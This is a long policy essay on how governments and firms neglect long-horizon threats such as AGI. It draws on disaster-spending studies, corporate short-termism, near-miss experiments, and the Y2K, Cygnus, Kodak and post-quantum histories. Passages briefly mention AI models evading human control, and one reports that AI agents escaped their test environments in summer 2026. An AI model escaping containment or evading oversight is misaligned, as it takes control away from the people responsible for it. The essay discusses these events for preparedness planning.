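In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the choice between preparing for superintelligence and defending things as they are. They sort opinions by two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether slow-changing institutions will limit how fast it does. In their view, many heads of AI companies believe AI could transform society but neglect the institutional limits, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who put most of their effort into slowing AI down. People with the opposite view recognize the limits but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and resist useful changes such as self-driving cars.

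Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both questions. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. One camp ignores the trials and the other only points them out, while Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how trials could be made faster and still safe. They regard alignment as one of several defences and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected. On this view, the minister should spend mainly on better institutions, which would also help with present harms.

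Some argue that early superintelligence would not leave institutions time to learn from failures and correct them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, says the urgency of governance and alignment work "cannot be overstated". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes a critic who thinks that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies may release. A hospital can learn from a bad scheduling system and replace it, but if a model helps someone make a pathogen or escapes its developer's control, the first failure may be too large to learn from.

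The disagreement is partly about whether AI can soon do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues found a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on messier ones, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but this estimate concerned well-specified tasks, so both findings can be true. If the gap closes within a year or two, institutional reform alone will be too slow. Someone who sees even a 10 percent chance of that has reason to fund a few cheap emergency measures, such as a legal power to delay a release, while spending most of the money on resilience.

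### Measures that serve both concerns

Many preparations for AGI would be useful against harms that AI is doing now.

| Measure | Use now | Use if AGI arrives early |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Finds products that injure, defraud or discriminate | Gives early evidence of AI escaping control |
| Independent testing | Checks companies' claims about accuracy and bias | Checks for dangerous abilities before release |
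| Protection for whistleblowers | Brings hidden faults to light | Brings unreleased models to officials' notice |
| Technical staff in agencies | Improves purchasing and enforcement | Lets ministers understand a crisis quickly |
| Benefits that can expand quickly | Help people who lose jobs to current AI | Help many more people at once |

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can make later catastrophes more likely. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer believe official statements would struggle to respond to any emergency.

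Whether a measure addresses both present harms and future risks depends on its details. The California and New York laws require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. A landlord's screening tool that turns away Black applicants would probably never appear in those reports. Legislators could widen the reporting duty to cover such tools, and the same office could receive both kinds of report. The Illinois law requires yearly audits by outside firms from 2028, but an auditor who looks only for catastrophic risks will not find biased hiring advice.

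Some measures against future AI risks do compete with work on present concerns. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on loss of control over AI has less time to examine fraud. Keeping the most capable models off the open internet may hinder terrorists, but it also stops independent researchers from examining those models for bias. Monitoring users' conversations for signs of weapons research somewhat reduces ordinary users' privacy.

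The conflict between future risks and present concerns may be sharpest in Congress. Brennen warns that a federal law on frontier models could badly disrupt state regulation if it also barred states from making their own rules. Legislators might then have to give up state laws on chatbots or insurance to get protection against future catastrophes.

Testing agencies also have to divide their staff between present and future risks. An agency head with 20 testers must decide how many will examine loan software and how many will look for signs that a new model can evade control. If agencies published how they divided their testers' time each year, researchers could begin to measure directly whether work on future risks displaces work on present ones.

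## Why voters, managers and officials neglect prevention

A minister who hires AI testers or sets up an income scheme that nobody needs yet may get no credit for it. The best evidence on whether voters reward such foresight comes from natural disasters, because governments spend money before and after them and then face elections.

### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared votes, disaster damage and federal spending across about 3,100 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending meant payments after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness spending meant flood control, training and similar work. The study compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or often floods would not distort the result.

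Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per resident gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or about $27,000 per extra vote nationally. Preparedness spending gained no detectable votes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparedness.

Yet preparedness was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar saved about $7.37. The total rises to about $15 when savings in later cycles are included, assuming 4 percent interest and that 6 percent of the protection wears out each year. These figures are rough, since the published standard error implies a saving of anywhere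 from $1.60 to $13 per dollar in the first cycle. They are also averages, and the next project may save less if governments did the most urgent ones first.

Relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may just like receiving money. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparation that reached them personally. Delay does not seem to be the main reason preparedness spending won no votes, because projects that began and ended within one presidential term won none either.

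In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that people can want prevention without rewarding it at elections. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent said government should put prevention before relief, and 20 percent preferred relief. Prevention also had majority support among Trump voters and people who distrusted the government. Respondents then judged an imaginary governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

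Real elections offer some support for this. Gilens and colleagues found 11 proposals dealing only with disaster preparedness that state legislatures put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of state legislatures' proposals on all subjects. But the sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what the governor had done, whereas voters in a real election may never hear about a strengthened levee. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that living through a disaster did not make people more willing to pay for preparedness, but learning that it was cheap or effective did.

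Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which voters wanted more spending on both preparedness and relief, while legislators assumed voters cared more about relief. Short told Georgia Tech that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation. Few large programmes meet all three conditions.

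Even well-informed voters may have a reason to punish politicians who spend on prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters cannot see politicians' motives. For example, a mayor who proposes an expensive flood wall may fear a flood or may owe a builder a favour. In the model, rational voters know that their leaders spend too little on prevention, but re-elect them anyway and would punish one who spent more. If hidden motives are the problem, independent audits would help more than telling voters to think ahead.

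In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, tried to make prevention more visible through Project Impact, which gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to plan with local businesses. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percent better in participating counties than elsewhere, relative to the previous election. They caution that the counties may have differed in other ways.

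Attention after a disaster can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina. By mid-2008, 2 percent of voters there named hurricane protection as the top concern. The questions were worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

### Companies and the next quarter

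Managers of listed companies report their profits every few months, and a disappointing figure can hurt both the share price and their careers. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed financial executives at 401 American firms. If they were about to miss a profit target, about 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the firm some value. Seventy-eight percent would give up some value to make profits look smoother.

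One question described a project that would return 16 percent to a firm whose capital cost 12 percent. The project was therefore worth doing, but it would reduce that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings without the project | Earnings with it | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
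| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, but the chance of approval is 21 percentage points lower when approving it means missing the forecast. One executive explained, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

Only about one in ten of the executives Graham and colleagues approached replied, and those who did were describing hypothetical choices. They answered soon after the Enron accounting scandal, when cutting a budget may have felt safer than adjusting the accounts. But people seldom admit that they would damage their own firm, so the true figures could be higher.

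*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared the investment of listed American firms with that of similar private ones, on the assumption that a few close owners put less pressure on managers to produce quick profits. The listed firms invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to profit news. In an earlier version of the research, described by NYU Stern, private firms invested nearly 10 percent of their assets each year, while listed firms invested 4 percent.

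Short-term pressure would produce that pattern across industries, but listed and private firms may also differ in ways the data do not capture. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in US tax returns, where listed firms invested more than comparable private ones, mainly because they spent more on research and development. Short-term pressure is probably real, but it does not reduce every kind of long-term investment.

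Shareholders have good reason to care about the distant future. If a company's dividends grow by 5 percent a year and investors discount them at 8 percent, the share of its value that comes from dividends more than ten years away is

(1.05 / 1.08)¹⁰ ≈ 75 percent.

AI is the most conspicuous current example of a long-term bet. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres that may take years to pay for themselves. When Meta raised its spending plans that October, its shares fell by about 11 percent in a day, but Alphabet's rose after a similar announcement. Investors seemed to be judging each company's chance of a return, not simply objecting to the wait.

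Companies may still not pay for prevention, because they keep much of the profit from a successful data centre, while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to other people. Suppose a company worth £10 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does £50 billion of damage, and could remove that risk for £200 million. The precaution would prevent £500 million of damage on average. But the shareholders can lose only their £10 billion, so the precaution is worth £100 million to them, and they would reject it even if they were perfectly patient.

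The 415 chief executives surveyed for *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) also said that they spent, on average, half of their planning time on the next 12 months. The figure was 43 percent a year earlier, but that survey covered only 165 people, so a different mix of firms may explain some of the rise. Heads of technology, media and telecommunications companies spent 16 percent of their planning time on horizons of five years or more, the lowest share in any industry.

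### Near misses, delay and shared responsibility

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people often learn the wrong lesson from disasters that almost happened. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked people, including NASA staff, to assess a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

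In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. They all had the same estimate of how likely a storm was to wreck it, but those who heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on.

When nobody knows the odds, people who survive a danger several times could sensibly worry less, because their survival is evidence that the danger is smaller than they feared. But the rover's operators already knew the odds, and good luck had not changed those odds.

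The way a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people became less cautious after hearing only that a house had escaped damage. Details that showed how close the harm had come, such as a tree landing on a neighbour's car, counteracted the effect. An AI company reporting an escaped agent could say that the agent caused no lasting harm, or it could list the systems the agent reached and explain what stopped it. Both accounts may be true, but a minister is more likely to act on the second.

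Officials who do recognise a danger may still put off dealing with it. *Present bias* is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, compared with everything later. In a model that the economist David Laibson popularised in 1997, a person multiplies all future costs and benefits by a fraction, β. Suppose β is 0.6, and a task costs 100 units of effort and brings 150 units of benefit a year later. Doing it today is worth

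0.6 × 150 − 100 = −10,

but planning to do it next year is worth

0.6 × (150 − 100) = 30.

The person sincerely intends to start next year. When next year comes, they face the same calculation and put the task off again.

The same bias can make people willing to commit themselves in advance. In *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi describe a company that offered employees a plan to save more each time they got a pay rise. Most of these employees had just turned down advice to save more immediately, but 78 percent joined the plan, and over 40 months their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay. Employees chose whether to join, so the increase partly reflects the kind of people who joined. A legislature could use the same approach by voting now, while the cost still feels distant, for money that a department will receive in two years.

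Bechtel and Mannino found that more patient people were more willing to pay for disaster preparedness. But Gilens and colleagues cite research in which people gave much more weight to uncertain future consequences when judging environmental policy than when managing their own money. Ministers may therefore be less impatient about public policy than experiments on personal savings suggest.

People also do less when they think someone else will act. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played them the sounds of another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. That fell to 62 percent among those who thought one other person could hear, and 31 percent among those who thought four others could.

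A low individual chance of acting matters less when one person's help is enough. If five people each have a 31 percent chance of acting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will act is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent. But preparation often needs several people to act. If an income scheme requires work from three departments, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of starting without an order, the chance that all three will start is only 22 percent. Making one minister responsible for the whole scheme addresses this problem.

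### When nothing happens

Healy and Malhotra suggest, though they did not test it, that voters undervalue preparedness because they cannot see how much damage there would have been without it. For example, voters can see what a flood wall cost, but if it holds, there are no ruined houses to see, and the people it saved do not know that it saved them.

A quiet decade is also what people would see if the danger had never been serious. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a threat is real. If it is real, it has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster within ten years without protection, and a 5 percent chance with it. After ten quiet years with protection, the minister should put the chance that the threat is real at

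0.95 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49 percent.

The minister has learned almost nothing from the quiet decade. Someone who forgot about the protection would use 0.70 instead of 0.95, get 41 percent, and be wrongly reassured. They might then vote to cut funding for the protection.

Officials should not be able to claim every uneventful year as a success. Researchers can check such claims by comparing protected places with unprotected ones, as Healy and Malhotra did with counties. Engineers can also count how often a defence was needed. Each time the Thames Barrier closes against a high tide, for instance, they can estimate how far the water would have risen without it.

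AI developers can run a model in a sealed test with its safeguards on and then off, and count how often it gives dangerous help. This shows whether the safeguards work, but not whether anyone would have used that help to hurt people. Advocates of prevention should say in advance what would make them less worried. If testers expect each new model to be better at evading human control, and several generations are no better at it, the testers should lower their estimate of the danger, even if that costs them part of their budget.

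### Institutions that speak for the future

Several countries have created institutions to counter short-term thinking. Few researchers have measured their effects. Institutions that produce reports have been easier to sustain than those that can obstruct a government.

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members respond to the government's report on the future, which comes out once each parliamentary term, and commission their own studies, but they rarely handle legislation. In *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio (2020) judged that the committee had limited direct influence on policy. It may have had more influence through its members, since one former chair, Jyrki Katainen, became prime minister, though nobody can say what he would have done differently without that experience.

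Wales has gone further with a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A Future Generations Commissioner can review their work and make recommendations, and bodies that refuse to follow them must publish their reasons. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway around Newport that was expected to cost well over £1 billion. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road even though a planning inspector had recommended it.

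This is the decision that the Welsh system is most likely to have changed, but Drakeford gave the cost and the environmental damage as reasons, so he might have rejected the road anyway. The law is also hard to enforce. When campaigners tried to use it that year to stop a school closure, a High Court judge described the duty it imposes as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

Stronger institutions have not lasted. In 2001 Israel created a commissioner for future generations, who could demand information from ministries and, in practice, delay bills by asking for time to comment on them. Parliament did not replace the first commissioner when his term ended in 2006. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but within four years a new government had reduced the post to that of a deputy. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a commissioner who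 can delay a government's plans needs protection from that government.

National risk registers list the dangers a country faces, with estimates of how likely and how harmful each would be. Britain has published one since 2008, and local emergency planners use it. But nobody has to spend money on a risk because it ranks high, as Britain's experience with pandemics would show. The assessment behind the register has covered only the next two years for deliberate attacks and the next five for other risks. An official using those limits in 2026 would leave out a danger expected in 2033, even if preparing for it took six years. Registers have clearly shaped plans, but nobody seems to have measured whether they shift money towards prevention.

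Independent agencies do change decisions, because they make the decisions themselves. Central banks are the best-studied example. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. Other economists, including Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997), found that the link largely disappeared after they allowed for other differences between countries. Anyone can also judge a central bank by checking the inflation rate against its target, but an AGI agency would have no such test. Independence would suit a narrow job, such as testing models and publishing the results, better than a general duty to prepare the country.

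Protected budgets have produced the most tangible results. A 2018 US law let FEMA set aside an amount equal to 6 percent of its estimated disaster grants for work done before disasters. Within a few years the agency had selected nearly 2,000 projects to receive about $4.5 billion. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the programme. Twenty states sued, and in December a federal judge ruled that ending it was unlawful. The law did not stop a new administration from halting the work, but it gave the states a way to challenge the decision, which a commissioner's report would not have done.

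### How far this applies to AGI

Politicians often neglect distant threats because a successor will have to deal with them, but AGI may arrive while current leaders are still in office. The early 2026 Kokotajlo forecast implied a 28 percent chance that AI matching top human experts would arrive before January 2029, when the current American presidential term ends. A president who believed that forecast would have a personal reason to prepare, but not one who accepted the much later dates given by most surveyed experts.

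An early arrival date for AGI would not necessarily change how voters behave, since they gave presidents no credit even for preparedness projects completed within one term. It might also push leaders towards measures they can announce before the next election, such as an evaluation team, and away from longer ones, such as a six-year income scheme.

The companies building advanced AI have warned that it could be catastrophic. Their warnings make the danger more visible, but they also create the problem that Gailmard and Patty describe. When an AI company asks for regulation, voters cannot easily tell whether it fears its product or wants rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Support for regulation from people who don't sell AI, such as academic scientists, should therefore persuade voters more than another warning from a chief executive.

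Pressure from competitors probably matters more than pressure from shareholders at the leading AI companies, whose investors have already shown that they will wait years for a profit. A company that delays a model for three months of testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while its competitors share the benefit of a safer industry and may take its customers. A rule that applies to every developer might solve that problem.

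The near-miss experiments seem to apply most directly to AI. AI agents escaped their test environments several times in the summer of 2026, and each time people could reasonably say that little harm had followed. Unlike Dillon and Tinsley's participants, officials cannot calculate the odds of a worse outcome, so they can even more easily treat good luck as proof of safety.

The disaster studies are a poorer guide to what prevention would be worth for AGI. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the return on a dollar spent on prevention because floods and storms strike some part of the United States every year. Nobody has comparable records for AGI. Governments that neglect flood defences can also send money after a flood. If AI causes mass unemployment, they could do the same for people who lose their jobs, provided a payment system exists. But if people permanently lost control of an AI system,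 there might be no government able to send relief.

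## Four long-horizon threats and what institutions did about them

AGI has not arrived, so no one can yet judge how well governments prepared for it. The closest comparisons are other threats that institutions knew about years ahead: the year 2000 computer problem, pandemics, the digital cameras that undid Kodak, and the quantum computers that may one day break today's encryption. These cases differ most in how precisely anyone knew the date. Programmers knew the year 2000 deadline to the second, but experts still disagree by a decade or more about when quantum computers might break encryption.

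### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. In 1999 a pension program could work out the age of someone born in 1935, because 99 − 35 = 64. In 2000 it would calculate 00 − 35 and get −35.

Bob Bemer, an American programmer, noticed the problem in 1958 and published warnings in 1971 and 1979, with little effect. Managers expected to replace their software long before 2000, but many never did. The subject reached a wide audience only after Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine *Computerworld* in 1993.

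By the late 1990s American leaders were under pressure to fix the year 2000 computer problem. Congress's auditors added it to their list of high-risk areas in 1997. In February 1998 President Clinton put John Koskinen in charge of the federal effort. Congressman Stephen Horn publicly gave each agency a letter grade. From August 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission expected listed companies to tell shareholders how ready they were, what the work was costing, what the risks were and what contingency plans they had. Lawyers warned directors that shareholders might sue them over a failure, so boards that had never discussed software began to discuss the problem.

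The US Department of Commerce estimated in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999) that the country would spend about $100 billion on Y2K, including over $8 billion by the federal government. The consultancy Gartner forecast worldwide spending of $300 billion to $600 billion. That figure is often quoted, but nobody has properly counted the total. Some of the money bought new computers that firms would have needed anyway.

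Institutions also rehearsed for the change to the year 2000. In spring 1999, about 400 Wall Street firms simulated several days of trading before and after the date change, and that September American power companies held a nationwide drill.

Few serious failures followed. The Pentagon lost the ability to process pictures from some of its spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Four women whose babies had the condition had been told that their risk was low.

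Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the repairs for Deloitte, argued in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that there were few failures because people had found and fixed the faults. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was unnecessary. Italy and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain and also had few problems. Only 28 percent of American schools had finished repairing their essential systems by September 1999, and about 1.5 million small American firms did nothing. On January 3, 2000, the first working day of the year, the US Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly its usual number.

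This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence that the repairs were unnecessary. Countries that started late relied less on computers, and they received corrected versions of software that American and British customers had already paid suppliers to fix. They could also learn from the early starters which equipment rarely failed. Comparing big spenders with small ones therefore tests whether the extra spending was worthwhile, but it shows little about what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

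Owners could repair a system in advance or wait and fix it if it broke, and the break-even rule helps to choose between the two. Suppose an unrepaired system has a 5 percent chance of failing. If a shop's till would cost £100 to check and repair and a failure would cost £700, waiting would lose £35 on average, so the shopkeeper should wait. If a bank's payment system would cost £2 million to repair and a failure would cost £200 million, waiting would lose £10 million on average, so the bank should repair it. Thomas was mostly concerned with systems like the bank's, and Quiggin's best examples are closer to the shop's, so both can be largely right. Nobody has measured how much of the $100 billion went on each kind.

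The radio documentary *The Surprising Legacy of Y2K*, by American RadioWorks, suggests that backup networks installed to prepare for Y2K also helped New York keep its telephones, subway and financial system running after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### Pandemic planning in Britain

British officials knew that a pandemic would come but not when. The national risk register had ranked pandemic influenza among the most serious dangers since its first edition in 2008. Its 2017 edition treated other new infectious diseases as a much smaller threat that might kill up to 100 people.

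In October 2016 the UK government rehearsed its response to a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. According to the government's *Annex A* (2020), more than 950 people took part over three days, including staff from the health department, 12 other departments, local services and several prisons. The exercise began in the seventh week of the imaginary outbreak, when the disease had already spread everywhere, so participants could practise coping with it but not containing it.

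*Annex B*, the UK government's official report on the exercise, judged that the command system was sound but that plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published in its evidence a paper that groups the report's 22 lessons into four areas: how central government works with local responders, which laws it might need to relax, how the public would react, and how to expand services when demand surges.

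Officials had completed eight of the 22 by June 2020, according to evidence given to the inquiry. The board overseeing the work did not meet for about a year from November 2018, while civil servants prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Ministers told the inquiry that the Brexit work had also helped, by training staff in crisis management and strengthening medical supplies. Both benefits are plausible, but the board could not finish its own list without meeting.

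The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, published the first report in July 2024. VaccineNation's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change* recounts that Britain had assumed it was one of the best-prepared countries in the world. Hallett found it "ill prepared". *UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic* (Ireland, 2024) quotes her best-known finding, that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planners had concentrated on influenza and on managing the effects of a disease. According to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, they had accepted a level of illness and death as inevitable and had not considered how to suppress the spread.

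Some of the money went on tools that worked only against influenza. Britain's National Audit Office found in 2013 that the health department had spent £424 million on Tamiflu, an influenza drug that does nothing against a coronavirus. But after Cygnus, officials also drafted an emergency law for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. The draft was useful because hospitals and courts need similar powers whichever virus is spreading. The same newspaper account therefore goes too far when it says that no lessons were learnt from Cygnus.

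Carrying out all 22 lessons would probably have improved the response without correcting the plan's central assumption. A smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, had dealt with a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. South Korea had a real outbreak of the same virus in 2015, which killed 38 people, and then changed its laws so that companies could supply tests quickly. British officials had discussed a similar danger in an exercise, but no deaths at home had forced them to act.

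The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made ten recommendations, including a much simpler system of responsibility, a nationwide exercise at least every three years, and an independent statutory body for preparedness. Such a body would give someone outside the departments the job of noticing when a board has stopped meeting.

### A preparedness ranking and its critics

A seemingly careful assessment supported Britain's reputation. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on 140 questions about their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand, ranked 35th, and Vietnam, ranked 50th, kept deaths very low in 2020, while the United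 States and Britain had some of the highest death tolls in the rich world.

Enoch Abbey, Banda Khalifa and colleagues compared the Global Health Security Index ranking with early COVID-19 results in rich countries and concluded that it was a poor guide (*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive...*, 2020). *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, *The Lancet*, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no clear link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government and one another.

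These comparisons are difficult because Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries with high scores have more of them. These countries also count deaths more fully. An invented example shows how much age matters. Two countries have a million people each, and in both the disease kills 1 percent of people over 65 and 0.05 percent of everyone else.

| | People over 65 | Deaths | Share of deaths counted | Official deaths |
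|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older country | 200,000 | 2,400 | All | 2,400 |
| Younger country | 50,000 | 975 | One third | 325 |

The older country reports more than seven times as many deaths, although its people were no more likely to die than people of the same age in the younger one.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and adjusted for age. After these corrections, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. Some of the team had worked on the index, which gave them a reason to look for a better result, but the corrections are reasonable in themselves. Estimates of excess deaths are also very uncertain in countries that keep poor records, and these countries often have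 low scores.

The index probably measured something useful when comparing all countries, because the poorest lack laboratories and hospital beds, but it was much worse at telling rich countries apart. A leader can have laboratories and written plans and still decide too late. Anyone designing an index of readiness for AGI would face the same difficulty, since it is much easier to count evaluators and strategies than to measure whether a minister would act on what they recommend.

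### Kodak and digital photography

Steven Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built a digital camera in 1975. It took 23 seconds to record a crude black-and-white picture on a cassette tape. Sasson later recalled that managers found it cute and told him to keep quiet about it.

In 1981 Sony announced an electronic camera, and Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, studied whether such cameras could replace film. His team looked at the likely cost of equipment, picture quality, and whether cameras, screens and printers would work together. As Barabba recounts in *The Decision Loom* (2011), they concluded that digital photography could eventually replace Kodak's main business but that the company had roughly ten years to prepare.

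The study forecast the direction well and the date cautiously. Film sales kept growing for most of the 1990s and peaked around 2000, almost twenty years after the study. A chief executive who had abandoned film in 1991 would have given up a decade of excellent profits.

Kodak acted on the warning. In 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for the drug company Sterling, partly to depend less on film, and sold it in pieces a few years later. By the early 1990s Kodak had spent about $5 billion on research into digital imaging. It also spent more than $500 million on Advantix, a film system launched in 1996. Later Advantix cameras had a digital screen for previewing pictures, but customers still had to buy film and pay for prints. In 2005 Kodak sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company, but in January 2012 it filed for bankruptcy.

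Scholars disagree about what went wrong. The 1981 study and the $5 billion are hard to reconcile with the popular account, in which managers failed to see digital photography coming. In *Disruptive Technology* (2009), Henry Lucas and Jie Mein Goh put more of the blame on a failure to act. They write that successive chief executives wanted to change the company, but middle managers, trained in a slow chemical business, could not adapt.

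Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, gave a third explanation in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016). Kodak earned high margins on colour film because very few companies could make it, but any competent electronics firm could buy the parts for a digital camera. Suppose a family spent £50 a year on film and prints, of which Kodak kept 60 percent, or £30. If the family instead bought a £200 digital camera from Kodak every four years and Kodak kept 10 percent, it would earn £5 a year, so even if it kept all its customers, it would lose five-sixths of its income from them.

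Shih had run part of the business and may have had reason to stress causes outside management's control, but the later history of cameras supports the argument. Camera phones soon eliminated most of the market for cheap digital cameras, so even if Kodak had succeeded in digital cameras, it would have had to change again within a decade.

The best evidence that Kodak had a better option comes from Fujifilm, its Japanese rival, which faced the same collapse in film sales. Fujifilm survived by using its knowledge of chemicals to make films for flat screens, medical products and cosmetics. But much of its new income came from outside photography, which fits Shih's view that cameras alone could not have replaced the income from film. It is also impossible to tell good judgement from luck with only one comparison, and Kodak had already tried pharmaceuticals and failed. Kodak's shareholders did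 keep one good chemical business, Eastman Chemical, which Kodak had spun off in 1994.

Kodak seems to have recognized the threat from digital photography and spent heavily on responding to it, but it looked for a replacement that would protect its film business and be just as profitable. An accountancy firm that wants AI to take over junior work without changing how it charges clients could make the same mistake.

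### Preparing for quantum computers

Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secrets over the internet, and it relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time. In 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Laboratories proved that a large quantum computer could solve the main ones easily, but nobody knew whether one could be built.

*Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Chen, Jordan and colleagues, 2016) set out the plan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It called the question of when a large quantum computer would exist "complicated and contentious". Some experts expected one within about 20 years, and some researchers thought a machine that could break a common form of encryption might be possible by 2030 for about a billion dollars. But existing public-key systems had taken almost 20 years to deploy, so the report concluded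 that preparation had to begin whether or not anyone could estimate the date.

NIST then ran an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries proposed new methods and tried to break one another's. It published the first three resulting standards in August 2024, eight years after the competition began. Most of the new methods need longer keys or signatures than the old ones, so engineers often have to change the surrounding software as well.

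Agencies still had to find and replace the old encryption. The *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which the White House budget office (OMB) sent to Congress in July 2024, estimated that moving the most important civilian federal systems to new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, a figure it called rough. It gave two reasons for starting before a quantum computer can break current encryption. First, spies can record encrypted data now and read it later, which is the danger behind Mosca's inequality. Second, some old equipment cannot run the new methods at all, and one such system can delay the others that connect to it.

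At that point the effort had standards, a cost estimate and a 2035 target. But Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024) that no single organisation was responsible for coordinating the strategy and that its documents set no performance measures. They recommended that the National Cyber Director take charge. Nine months later, the Director's office told them it had no comments.

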